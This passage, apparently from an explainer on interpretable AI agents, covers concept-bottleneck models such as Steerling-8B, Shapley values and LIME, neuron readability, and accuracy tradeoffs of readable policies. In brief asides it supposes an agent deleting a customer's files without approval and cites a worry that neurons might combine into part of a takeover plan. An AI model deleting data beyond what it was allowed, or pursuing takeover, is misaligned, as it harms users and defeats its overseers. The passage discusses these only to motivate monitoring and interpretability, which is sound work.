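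Training Steerling-8B took about 250 times as much computing power as training the largest of the small models with concepts. Its prediction error was 2.72, close to the 2.61 that the researchers had forecast from the small models. This shows that models with concepts improve predictably as computing power increases. Measuring how much the concepts worsen predictions at this size would require a comparison with an ordinary model trained on the same data with the same computing power.

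Guide Labs instead compared Steerling-8B with other organisations' models of similar size. The table gives average percentage scores on seven tests before the models were trained to follow instructions and on a partly different set of six tests afterwards.

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
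| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not included |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, Steerling-8B was about 11 per cent below the average of the other six, which fits the company's claim of "approximately 10%". After instruction training, it was about 26 per cent below the average of the remaining five. The other models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing, so some of the gap, perhaps most of it, is unrelated to concepts. Most of their scores also come from their own developers, who may have run the tests differently. The other models all date from 2025 or earlier, so matching them would not make Steerling-8B competitive with today's leading systems.

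Guide Labs also reports that several measures of readability improve as models grow. Instruction training raised the share of the score that came from concepts to 89.3 per cent, but it also nearly doubled the overlap between named and unnamed concepts. With more overlap, removing a named concept is less likely to remove the information it stands for.

### What remains opaque

The designs differ in which part of the computation they open up.

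| Design | What people can read | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Basic concept bottleneck | The value of each concept and, if ψ is simple, how the output depends on it | How the network gets the concepts from the input, and any information that leaks into them |
| SCoBots | The objects, their relations and the choice of action | How the program finds the objects, if it uses a neural network |
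| Weight-sparse transformer (Gao and colleagues) | A few complete circuits, down to single connections | Most of the rest of the network |
| Steerling-8B (Madsen and colleagues) | How many points each named concept adds to a token's score | How the network activates the concepts, what the unnamed ones mean, and the residual |

A developer who wants to know whether a robot saw an obstacle would do best with a concept bottleneck, because the answer is one of the bottleneck's named values. A sparse circuit is more useful for learning how a network carries out a procedure, such as counting brackets. It could reveal a flaw that is not on any list of concepts, such as the averaging error.

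Steerling-8B's concepts are less suited to explaining an agent's decisions, because most of them describe what a text is about and few describe goals or reasons. If an agent built on the model deleted a customer's files, the record might show that concepts such as "file management" raised the score of the word "delete", but it wouldn't show why the agent chose to delete them. Madsen and colleagues suggest monitoring agents through their concepts as future work, and say that the list of concepts could grow and adapt. The list would need concepts like "the user has not approved this", and correctly labelled training examples of them.

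## The case for keeping the opaque agent and measuring what its inputs do

Concept bottlenecks and sparse training only help developers who are willing to train a new model. Many people who need to understand an agent can't or won't do that, perhaps because the agent is already at work in a warehouse, belongs to another company, or does its job better than any readable agent yet built. They can still leave it as it is and measure how its inputs affect its actions.

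### Reasons to keep the agent

The simplest reason to keep the opaque agent is that testing it leaves its performance unchanged, whereas copying it into a readable form can make it perform much worse. The tree that Ringer and Tokic copied from a network controlling a two-legged walker collected less than half of the network's reward.

People can also test an agent that someone else built. In *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) explain a model with small decision trees, using only the model's outputs. An auditor could use their method on a company's agent without seeing its weights, if the company lets the auditor run the agent.

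For such an auditor, a tree that is easy to read may often disagree with the model, while one that rarely disagrees may be too large to read. Joshi and colleagues therefore produce several trees. Suppose one has 4 questions and agrees with the model in 85 per cent of cases, and another has 12 and agrees in 93 per cent. The first is smaller and the second agrees more often, so the method keeps both and lets the auditor choose. It would discard a tree with 6 questions and 80 per cent agreement, because the four-question tree is smaller and agrees more often. A logic solver then checks that no tree scores slightly better than those kept, although a much better tree may still exist. These percentages measure fidelity, so even the 12-question tree could identify the wrong inputs.

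A third reason is that an opaque agent may have learned something that nobody could have written as rules. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) reports that researchers have since gained valuable insights into its strategies by studying the inside of its network. If its developers had allowed only strategies that people could already state, researchers would have had less to discover.

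It is hard to prove that no set of rules could do an opaque agent's job. Failing to find one may only mean the search was poor, and the controllers that GPT-6 Astra wrote for StarCraft and walking show how quickly searches are improving. A readable program can also contain a strategy that nobody knew before. The argument for keeping an opaque agent is strongest when it clearly outperforms every readable one so far, and it weakens as readable agents catch up.

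### Teams of trained agents

Poupart and colleagues recommend "direct interpretability" for groups of agents that train together, such as teams of robots. This means explaining the trained networks themselves, without building readable agents or extracting readable copies.

One argument for keeping the opaque agent is that a team's behaviour emerges during training. A developer who fixes a readable structure in advance has to guess what will matter, and may leave no room for unexpected forms of cooperation. Another argument is that copying an opaque agent into a readable one takes a lot of computing power and doesn't scale well to large systems. Some agents also develop their own signals during training, so nobody can list the named concepts in advance. An experimenter can still change a message after training and see how the receiving agent reacts.

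Someone with access to the weights can experiment on a network's internal values as well as its inputs. For example, researchers have made an agent favour a different goal by adding fixed amounts to some of its internal values, a method called activation steering. Poupart and colleagues suggest using this method to make the members of a swarm more cooperative. They also suggest comparing agents' internal values to find which agents have taken on similar roles, and editing a network to remove a dangerous behaviour without retraining it.

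Most of these uses are proposals, and the paper reports no experiments of its own. For small teams, copying works better than the paper's general argument suggests, since Milani and colleagues' decision trees showed which target each defender was watching. Poupart and colleagues also acknowledge weaknesses in their approach: some explanations turn out to be illusions, many do little to predict what a network will do, and there is no known correct explanation to compare them with.

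### The effect of one input

The basic measurement is simple. Let f(x) be 1 if the agent brakes when its inputs are x and 0 if it drives on. The effect of input i is the change in the expected output when someone sets that input by hand:

effect of i = E[f(x) with xᵢ set to 1] − E[f(x) with xᵢ set to 0],

where E is the average over the recorded situations. To estimate it for the warning lamp of the braking robot, an engineer would do the following:

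1. Take a recorded situation.
2. Set the lamp reading to "on", leave the other readings alone, and run the controller.
3. Set the lamp reading to "off" and run the controller again.
4. Subtract the second output from the first.
5. Repeat this for many recorded situations and average the differences.

The robot's records contain four kinds of situation, all equally common. The table shows the difference for each input in each of them.

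| Recorded situation | Lamp | Speed | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle, lamp off, slow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No obstacle, lamp off, fast | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle near, lamp on, slow | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Obstacle near, lamp on, fast | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average effect | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The records alone would make the obstacle look exactly as important as the lamp.

These effects come from changing the robot's readings. If someone puts a real box in front of the robot, the lamp comes on, and the robot brakes if it is moving fast. A real obstacle therefore has an average effect of 0.5, while the obstacle reading has none. Both figures are correct, so anyone reporting an effect has to say whether it comes from changing the reading or changing the world.

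An average effect of zero also doesn't prove that the agent ignores an input. For example, a controller might brake when exactly one of two switches, A and B, is on. Turning on A makes it brake if B is off and stops it braking if B is on. If B is on half the time, these effects average to zero, even though A affects every decision.

### Shapley values

Engineers investigating a crash usually want to know about one decision. Suppose the robot braked with all three inputs on. Switching off the lamp alone changes the output from 1 to 0, and so does switching off speed alone. If each input scores 1 for changing the output, the scores add up to 2, although there was only one decision to explain. A controller that brakes when either the lamp or the obstacle reading is on has the opposite problem. When both are on, switching off either one alone changes nothing, so both would score zero.

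Shapley values avoid this by adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the idea with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has 2, and a vote needs a majority. Any two parties can pass it together, but none can pass it alone. If the parties join in a random order, the second to join always completes the majority. Each party is second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit, regardless of how many seats it has.

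For a model, the players are the inputs. Let v(C) be the model's expected output when only the inputs in the set C are known. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C with i) − v(C) ],

where the sum runs over every set C that doesn't contain i, and |C| is the number of inputs in C. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in C come before i. The other bracket is how much the output changes when i joins them.

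The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only way of dividing credit that obeys four rules:

- The scores add up to the difference between the output with all inputs known and the output with none known.
- Two inputs that always make the same difference get the same score.
- An input that never makes a difference gets zero.
- If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

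### What to put in place of a missing input

A network needs a value for every input, so v(C) is undefined until someone chooses how to fill in the inputs missing from C. Beechey and colleagues describe two common approaches. One draws the missing values from the records regardless of the known inputs. The other draws them only from records that match the known inputs, which preserves the correlations in the data.

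For the robot, the two ways of filling in unknown inputs differ when the obstacle is known and the lamp isn't. Independent filling turns the lamp on half the time, while filling from correlations always turns it on, because in the records the lamp is on whenever an obstacle is near. The table gives the resulting probability of braking for every set of known inputs when all three inputs are actually on.

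| Known inputs | Filled in independently | Filled in from correlations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Lamp | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Speed | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Obstacle | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Lamp and speed | 1 | 1 |
| Lamp and obstacle | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Speed and obstacle | 1/2 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

With independent filling, the lamp adds 1/4 when it comes first, 1/2 when it comes after speed, 1/4 after the obstacle and 1/2 when it comes last. It comes first in two of the six orders, last in two, and second after each of the others in one. Its Shapley value is therefore (2 × 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 2 × 1/2) / 6 = 3/8. With correlated filling, the lamp adds nothing once the obstacle is known, and the sum falls to (2 × 1/4 + 1/2 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 1/6. The same calculation for the other inputs gives these scores:

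| Input | Filled in independently | Filled in from correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 3/8 | 1/6 |
| Speed | 3/8 | 5/12 |
| Obstacle | 0 | 1/6 |
| Total | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Both columns add up to 3/4, the difference between braking for certain now and braking in a quarter of all situations. But correlated filling gives the obstacle reading as much credit as the lamp, even though the controller does not use that reading.

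Shapley's rules allow this. An input gets zero if it never changes v, but with correlated filling, learning about the obstacle does change v, because it reveals that the lamp must be on. Both columns obey all four rules, so a proof that Shapley values are the only fair division doesn't show which column is right.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued in 2020 for filling in missing inputs independently of the known ones, because a model's output depends on the values it is given, regardless of which values normally occur together. Independent filling amounts to setting the known inputs by hand. This breaks their links with the rest, so an input that the model ignores always gets an attribution of zero.

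The main objection is that independent filling tests situations that never occur. To find out what happens when only speed and the obstacle are known, it runs the robot with an obstacle near and the lamp off, a combination that isn't in the records. For this reason, Frye and colleagues, also in 2020, defended filling that stays close to real data. The model wasn't trained on impossible situations, so its behaviour in them may be arbitrary. The problem is worse for an agent that works from camera images, because replacing half the pixels with pixels from another picture produces an image unlike anything in the network's training data. Developers can reduce the problem by training the model on inputs with parts missing, as Guide Labs did with Steerling-8B.

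Chen and colleagues took a middle position the same year, arguing that the right choice depends on whether an explanation should describe the model or the data. A technician who wants to know whether the lamp can be removed needs the independent scores. A pedestrian who can see the obstacle but not the lamp can use the correlation between obstacles and braking to predict whether the robot will stop.

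Independent filling gives the right answer for the robot if the standard is faithfulness. The impossible situation, an obstacle with the lamp off, also matters because the robot will face it when the bulb burns out. It is much less clear that an agent's reaction to two photographs mixed pixel by pixel matters.

Some tools replace every missing input with a fixed baseline value, such as zero or a black pixel, instead of averaging. The scores then depend on the baseline. If it is "everything off", the lamp and speed get 1/2 each. If it is "lamp off, moving fast, no obstacle", the lamp gets 1 and speed gets 0, because speed is the same in the baseline as in the decision. Each set of scores explains why the robot braked in this situation but wouldn't have in the baseline one, so the scores mean little to a reader who doesn't know the baseline.

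### Too many inputs to test them all

Computing exact Shapley values means calculating v for every set of inputs, and n inputs have 2ⁿ sets. The robot has three inputs, so it has 8 sets. With thirty inputs, explaining one decision would take about 18 minutes at a million sets per second. For an agent whose inputs are the thousands of pixels in a small image, the calculation could never finish.

Tools therefore estimate the scores, usually by trying a random sample of orders. With independent filling, the lamp's contribution is 1/4 in half of the orders and 1/2 in the other half. After 100 random orders, the average is typically within about 0.01 of the true value of 3/8. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many. Sampling doesn't help with the choice of filling. Even a precise estimate of 1/6 for the obstacle misleads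 a reader who takes it to mean that the controller uses the obstacle reading.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, takes a different shortcut. It describes the model near one decision with a simple formula:

1. Make many altered copies of the input, for example by switching some of its parts off.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
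4. Fit a weighted sum of the inputs to the model's outputs, and report its coefficients as the scores.

Suppose the robot again has all three inputs on, LIME tries all eight combinations, and each changed input halves a copy's weight. The best-fitting formula is then 2/3 × lamp + 2/3 × speed − 4/9, which correctly leaves out the obstacle. For the original situation, the formula gives 8/9 instead of the true output of 1, because a sum cannot exactly match a rule that needs both inputs at once.

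The scores also depend on how quickly the weights fall. If each change cuts the weight to a tenth, the coefficients for lamp and speed rise from 2/3 to 10/11. If all copies count equally, the coefficients fall to 1/2, the same as the average effects. The controller is the same in all three cases, so two people can use LIME on the same decision and report different numbers without either making a mistake.

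### From one action to a whole episode

Most of this theory was developed for models that make one prediction at a time. An agent acts repeatedly, so an input can strongly affect one action without affecting the final result. Suppose the robot gets three chances to brake before it reaches an obstacle, and braking once is enough. If a fault hides the lamp for one step, the robot doesn't brake at that step, but it brakes at the next one and arrives safely. If the fault lasts for all three steps, the robot crashes. Adding the effects of three separate one-step faults on the final result would give zero, which badly underestimates the danger.

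Beechey and colleagues therefore distinguish between explaining an agent's behaviour (which action it takes), explaining its outcomes (how much reward it then collects) and explaining predictions of those outcomes. Many agents make such predictions themselves, using a value function that estimates how much reward is still to come.

The three scores can be very different. Suppose the lamp is on and the robot is moving fast towards an obstacle, with one last chance to brake. Braking makes the robot late and earns a reward of 8, a fast trip without an obstacle earns 10, and a crash earns −100. In this example, both the controller and the value function use only speed and the lamp. The table shows what the lamp adds when speed is already known.

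| What the explanation is about | Lamp hidden | Lamp known | Lamp's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of braking | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Prediction: the value function's estimate | 9 | 8 | −1 |
| Outcome: expected reward | −46 | 8 | +54 |

Hiding the lamp from the value function makes its estimate 9, the average of 8 and 10. Showing that the lamp is on lowers the estimate to 8, because the lamp means a delay, so the lamp gets −1. Hiding the lamp from the robot makes it brake only half the time and crash the other half, for an average reward of (8 − 100) / 2 = −46. Seeing the lamp therefore raises the robot's average reward by 54 points, from −46 to 8. An engineer who mistook the value function's score for an effect on reward would conclude that the robot does slightly better without the lamp.

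*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, identifies the source of this mistake. Shapley values for a value function assume that the agent will still see all its inputs when it acts, so they leave out the crash. The paper concludes that these scores explain neither the agent's behaviour nor its performance. Scores for the policy explain the agent's decisions, but not how well it performs. Beechey and colleagues report that earlier work often confused value estimates, behaviour and performance, and that none of it explained performance.

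The 2023 paper's approach doesn't end the dispute over missing inputs. For value functions, it fills them in a way that follows the correlations in the data, which can give credit to an input the function ignores. Explaining outcomes also takes more work than explaining a single action, because it requires finding out what would happen if the agent acted without the input. For the robot, that means simulated crashes, and for an agent that deals with patients or customers, there may be no safe way to find out.

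*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents FastSVERL, a system that reduces the computation these explanations need. It trains a model to estimate the Shapley values directly, so each explanation takes a single calculation instead of thousands of samples. FastSVERL can learn from data the agent has already collected and can update its explanations while the agent is still learning. However, users must rely on a second trained model, whose estimates can be wrong. The researchers focused on agents that choose from a fixed set of actions, and they left tests of whether the scores help people for later work.

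Feature scores also don't show what an action is for. In 2020, Madumal and colleagues proposed action influence models to explain this. A person diagrams how each action affects the quantities in the task and how those quantities affect each other, and a program estimates the strength of each link from data from the agent. The system can then explain an action by following the links to the reward. For example, braking lowers the speed, which prevents a collision and so preserves the reward.

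Such a chain describes the task, not necessarily the agent's reason for choosing the action. The robot's braking does prevent collisions, but the controller brakes because of the lamp and has no access to the reason shown in the diagram. Drawing the diagram also requires knowledge of the task, whereas computing Shapley values does not.

### Cammarata's claim about neurons

Input scores don't show how a network gets from its inputs to its action. If people could read its neurons too, there would be less need for concept bottlenecks or sparse training. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the AI start-up Goodfire argues that people can mostly read the neurons even in ordinary networks. He calls his argument a working hypothesis.

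Cammarata argues against a view he helped establish. In 2020 he and his colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It became a standard example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things, and superposition, the idea that concepts share neurons, became the leading explanation. Many researchers concluded that they would have to separate these concepts before they could study a network. They often do this by training a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent the network's internal values as a longer list of simpler features. The second model only approximates the network, so studying it raises the same problem as studying a decision tree copied from an agent.

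Cammarata re-examined the cat-and-car neuron and concluded that it detects a V shape. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes suppress it. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

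He thinks many apparently mixed neurons developed in a similar way, by spreading from one meaning to related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also blames outdated network designs. When he trained InceptionV1 with later design improvements, on the same data and at the same size, he found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

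For Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, Cammarata gives preliminary estimates for "neuron poles", which count a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. About 90 per cent have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023 his project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 per cent of neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. The two figures come from different models and standards, and the blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against treating them as a like-for-like improvement. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL.

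Cammarata acknowledges that all these percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many of a neuron's weak responses one includes. His "Titanic" neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too loose and that several of the examples still mix meanings, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Independent researchers could settle part of this by labelling the same neurons without seeing his labels, then testing how well each label predicts the neuron's responses to new text.

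Barez and colleagues recall that in 2015 and 2016 researchers inspecting older language networks by hand found readable neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Cammarata's new claim is that most neurons are readable, including those in models with trillions of parameters. A companion paper is supposed to provide the details for the largest models.

His critics also doubt how much it would help. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. It also says that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of leading models' workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be roughly right, because knowing what makes a neuron respond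 is only a small part of knowing how the network reaches an answer.

Even when most neurons are labelled, most decisions can remain unexplained. Suppose people understand 97 per cent of neurons, and a decision depends on 100 neurons. If the neurons they don't understand are scattered at random, the chance that they understand all 100 is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Cammarata expects the remaining neurons to get easier to understand as the ones around them become clear, like the last words in a crossword.

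A label can also correctly describe when a neuron responds without describing what it does. Some of the "unrelated jobs" that a labelling tool found for the Titanic neuron were cases where the next word was "boat". The tool used only the preceding text, so it did not detect the neuron's role in predicting the next word. To find out what a neuron does, researchers have to set its value by hand and compare the outputs, as the engineer did with the lamp.

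Testing neurons one by one would still miss what they do together. Nanda worries that a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks could combine to form part of a plan to take over the world, which no one could guess from either label. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so there are about 47 billion pairs to test, and larger groups would add many more.

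## How much performance simple agents give up

A readable agent can perform better than an opaque one, although people who keep opaque agents usually expect it to do worse. Every decision tree with at most seven questions is also a tree with at most a thousand, so the best tree under the larger limit is at least as good as the best under the smaller one. But developers get whichever model their training method finds with the data they have, rather than the best possible one, and allowing a wider choice of models can make the result worse.

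### How a simpler model can win

The error of a trained model on new cases has three parts:

error = noise + approximation error + estimation error.

Noise is the part of the error that no model could avoid. Approximation error is how much worse the best model of the chosen kind is than the best model of any kind. Estimation error is how much worse the trained model is than the best model of the chosen kind. Allowing more complex models never raises the approximation error and may lower it, but it usually raises the estimation error, because more details have to be learned from the same data.

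Suppose a delivery robot predicts trip times in a city with eight districts. Trips average 28 minutes in four districts and 32 in the other four. Single trips vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, so the noise, measured as a squared error, is 10² = 100. One model uses a single average for the whole city, and another uses a separate average for each district. The best single prediction is 30 minutes, which is 2 minutes off each district's average, so the city model has an approximation error of 2² = 4, while the district model has none. But an average of n trips has an expected squared error of 100/n, and the district model has to divide its records among eight averages, which makes each one less precise.

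| Trips recorded | City model: approximation + estimation | District model: approximation + estimation |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 + 1.25 = 5.25 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| 800 | 4 + 0.13 = 4.13 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

If the trips are spread evenly over the districts, the city model is better until the robot has recorded 175 trips. After that, the district model is better, and its advantage grows with more data.

This argument for simple models is stronger when an agent has to learn from the records of a few hundred patients than when it trains in a simulator, which the developer can run for longer to produce more data.

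Approximation error depends on a model's form as well as its size. Suppose a robot should brake when an odd number of three switches are on, and each switch is on half the time, independently of the others. A tree with seven questions gets every case right. An additive model adds up a separate contribution from each input, and the best-fitting one predicts a 50 per cent chance of braking every time. Adding a contribution for each pair of switches doesn't change this, because knowing the state of any two switches doesn't help predict the answer without the third. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) states more generally that additive models lose performance on data dominated by such high-order interactions.

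### Predictions from tables

Most of the evidence on lost accuracy comes from tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is a named input. The opaque model in these comparisons is usually a set of boosted decision trees, which are many small trees trained in sequence, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones, with their outputs added together. Although people can read any one tree, they can't follow how hundreds of them combine to produce a result.

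*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compares 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets, chosen from 1,053 because they represented real prediction tasks. It rates the models with Elo scores, as in chess. A model rated 400 points above another should win ten comparisons for every one it loses, and a random forest with default settings is rated 1000. A tuned linear model was rated 882 and CatBoost, a tuned boosted-tree program, 1475. With this 593-point gap, CatBoost should beat the linear model in about 97 per cent of comparisons.

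Elo counts wins regardless of margin, so the size of the errors matters too. On average, the best method's error on a dataset was 31.4 per cent lower than the linear model's and 7.8 per cent lower than CatBoost's. The linear model therefore gave up a good deal of accuracy on average, though its rating implies that it would still beat the default random forest about a third of the time.

Readable models that are more flexible than a linear one can do much better. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model that learns a curve for each input and adds contributions from some pairs of inputs. A user can see from each curve, for example, how predicted risk changes with age. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) compare the EBM with XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*. The scores below are the probability that a model ranks a random positive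 case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Credit card fraud | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.851 | 0.898 |

The EBM matched XGBoost on income and fraud. On heart disease, the smallest of the three datasets, even logistic regression beat XGBoost, which the theory suggests can happen when data are scarce. But logistic regression's score there had a standard deviation of 0.030, and when Liyanage and Thayasivam trained the EBM themselves, it scored 0.887 instead of 0.898. The figures in the table come from the documentation of the software package that includes the EBM, and three datasets are too few to establish a general rule.

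*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, but only with one another. In the 137 tasks that required predicting a number, EBMs ranked first. The difference in scores between EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation that fits the data, was not statistically significant. Small decision trees and linear models did clearly worse. In the 79 yes/no tasks, EBMs had a slight lead, and the scores of most other methods were hard to tell apart. So even among readable models, choosing one of the simplest forms can reduce accuracy, depending on the task.

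The study also shows both kinds of error. Symbolic regression did especially well on small datasets but did worse relative to other methods as datasets grew. Its equations stayed short however much data it had, and longer training didn't help. The researchers think its strong bias toward short equations kept it from capturing finer patterns. The city model has the same disadvantage after 175 trips.

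Tabular foundation models complicate the idea that small datasets favour simple models. These are large neural networks trained in advance on many other tables. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained entirely on artificial tables. For a new table, the model uses the rows with known answers as part of its input and predicts the missing answers without changing its weights. Much of its information about plausible patterns comes from the earlier training, so a small new table need not mean a large estimation error. Erickson and colleagues found that such models dominated on the smaller datasets in their benchmark, though the benchmark leaves out tables with fewer than 500 training rows.

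The opaque models have improved quickly since then. On the same benchmark, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports a rating of 1866 for its model, and *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports 1998 for the leading model, LimiX-2-1016. Both reports come from foundation model developers. Ratings also shift as new models join, so the gap from the linear model's 882 in 2025 is only approximate. Foundation models also lead the regression ranking on BeyondArena, which includes tests on later periods and on groups missing from the training data. An EBM that matched XGBoost may therefore still be behind the best current opaque model.

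### Forty thousand copied policies

Prediction results are an imperfect guide to how well agents perform, because an agent's mistakes change the situations it faces next. In the broadest test on agents, Kohler and colleagues copied trained neural networks into about 40,000 policies across 16 tasks: eight classic control problems, four simulated MuJoCo robots and four Atari games. The copies were linear formulas, ordinary decision trees with 4 to 128 nodes, oblique trees of the same sizes (which split on weighted sums of inputs), and networks with two layers of 2 to 16 units.

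The researchers produced about 35,000 policies for classic control, 5,000 for the robots and 400 for the Atari games, using plain copying, DAgger and the weighted version of DAgger that VIPER is based on.

Their two measures of readability, running time and program size, work only because they first rewrote every policy as plain Python. A program can otherwise load a policy from a file and call a "predict" function, and that code looks the same for a tiny tree and a large one. Before the rewriting, policies of the same kind got almost the same readability scores even when their sizes were very different.

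For each task, Kohler and colleagues kept the highest-scoring policy of each kind and retested it on 100 new episodes. The table shows four of the tasks. A policy "solved" a task if its average reward passed the threshold.

| Task | Inputs | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 8 | 200 | A small network gave the best balance of reward and readability |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 17 | 3,000 | Some relatively readable policies solved it |
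| Pong | 20 | 14 | Some relatively readable policies solved it, and a tree gave the best balance |
| Seaquest (a submarine game) | 180 | 2,000 | No policy solved it |

No kind of policy was best in every environment. Small networks tended to score highest in classic control and trees in the Atari games. The copies almost always matched the original networks in classic control, but on average they scored lower than the originals in the robot tasks and Atari games. Those averages include very small policies that nobody would deploy, so they overstate how much performance a developer would lose by choosing the best copy.

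Counting a task as "solved" can also hide a large loss in performance. Kohler and colleagues set some of the thresholds by judgement, especially for the robots, because they found the usual ones too strict. Their HalfCheetah threshold of 3,000 is about a third of what Ringer and Tokic's network earned on its half-cheetah task, and well below what even their copied tree earned. A policy can therefore pass while making the cheetah run much more slowly than a good network would.

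In Pong, only policies above a certain level of readability solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that limiting complexity can act as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting accidental details of its training data. That would lower estimation error. But they trained the small networks with standard settings and a fixed number of steps, so poor training may explain the result just as well.

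The failure in Seaquest fits a broader pattern, in which the number of inputs to a task helps predict how readable its good policies are. The researchers trained a random forest to predict readability from facts about the task. The number of inputs accounted for about 81 per cent of the forest's feature importance when readability was measured by running time, and about 36 per cent when it was measured by program size. These estimates rest on only sixteen tasks, and part of the link is arithmetic. For each action, a linear policy needs one weight per input plus a constant, which comes to 126 numbers in Pong and 3,258 in Seaquest.

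Seaquest may still have a readable solution. Kohler and colleagues tried roughly 100 policies per Atari game, all small and all copied from existing networks. VIPER's perfect Pong tree had 769 nodes, six times the limit Kohler and colleagues set. Readable policies can also be made without copying a network, as the controllers written by GPT-6 Astra show.

### A proof for mazes

For one family of tasks, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, proved that a tree can be as good as any policy. Their agent knows its own coordinates and moves one step at a time along one axis. It has to reach a goal by the shortest route around k obstacles, which are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. In a maze with d dimensions, there is always an optimal tree whose depth grows no faster than

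log k + 2ᵈ,

up to a constant factor. Each question in the tree can compare a weighted sum of the coordinates with a threshold.

The proof for a flat maze works like this:

1. Extend every side of every obstacle into a line across the whole maze, and draw a horizontal and a vertical line through the goal. The lines divide the maze into rectangles, and each rectangle is either completely free or completely blocked.
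2. The agent can only move up, down, left or right, so all direct routes across a free rectangle have the same length. Any shortest route can therefore be rearranged, without making it longer, so that it runs from one crossing of the lines to the next.
3. The infinitely many positions in the maze then reduce to a finite set of crossings, and a standard algorithm finds the shortest distance from each crossing to the goal.
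4. The tree asks where the agent is, halving the remaining lines with each question. It then compares the routes through the corners of the agent's rectangle and sends the agent to the best one.

With 100 obstacles, there are up to 201 vertical and 201 horizontal lines. Finding the rectangle takes about eight questions in each direction, and choosing among four corners takes three more, so a decision needs about 19 questions. A person could follow one decision, but the lines can create about 40,000 rectangles, and the tree may need separate leaves for each, so nobody could read all of it. The theorem limits the tree's depth but not its size. Kohler and colleagues object that Mansour and colleagues count the policy as interpretable because it is a tree, without measuring whether people could read it.

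The term 2ᵈ also grows quickly. In ten dimensions, a box has 1,024 corners, and comparing them one by one takes 1,023 questions. The proof assumes a fully known maze and allows only one kind of randomness, a fixed chance that a move fails and the agent stays where it is. Mansour and colleagues suggest that drug doses in intensive care could be treated as a maze whose obstacles are unsafe doses. A patient whose condition changes unpredictably would violate the proof's assumptions.

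The theorem refutes the claim that readable agents must always perform worse, but developers can't use it to predict performance in a task without this structure. Mansour and colleagues themselves list protein folding, Go, chess and Atari as areas that had opaque policies but no known interpretable ones in 2022. Their claim was too broad for Atari, since VIPER's tree had already played Pong perfectly from numerical inputs.

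### Few inputs with clear meanings

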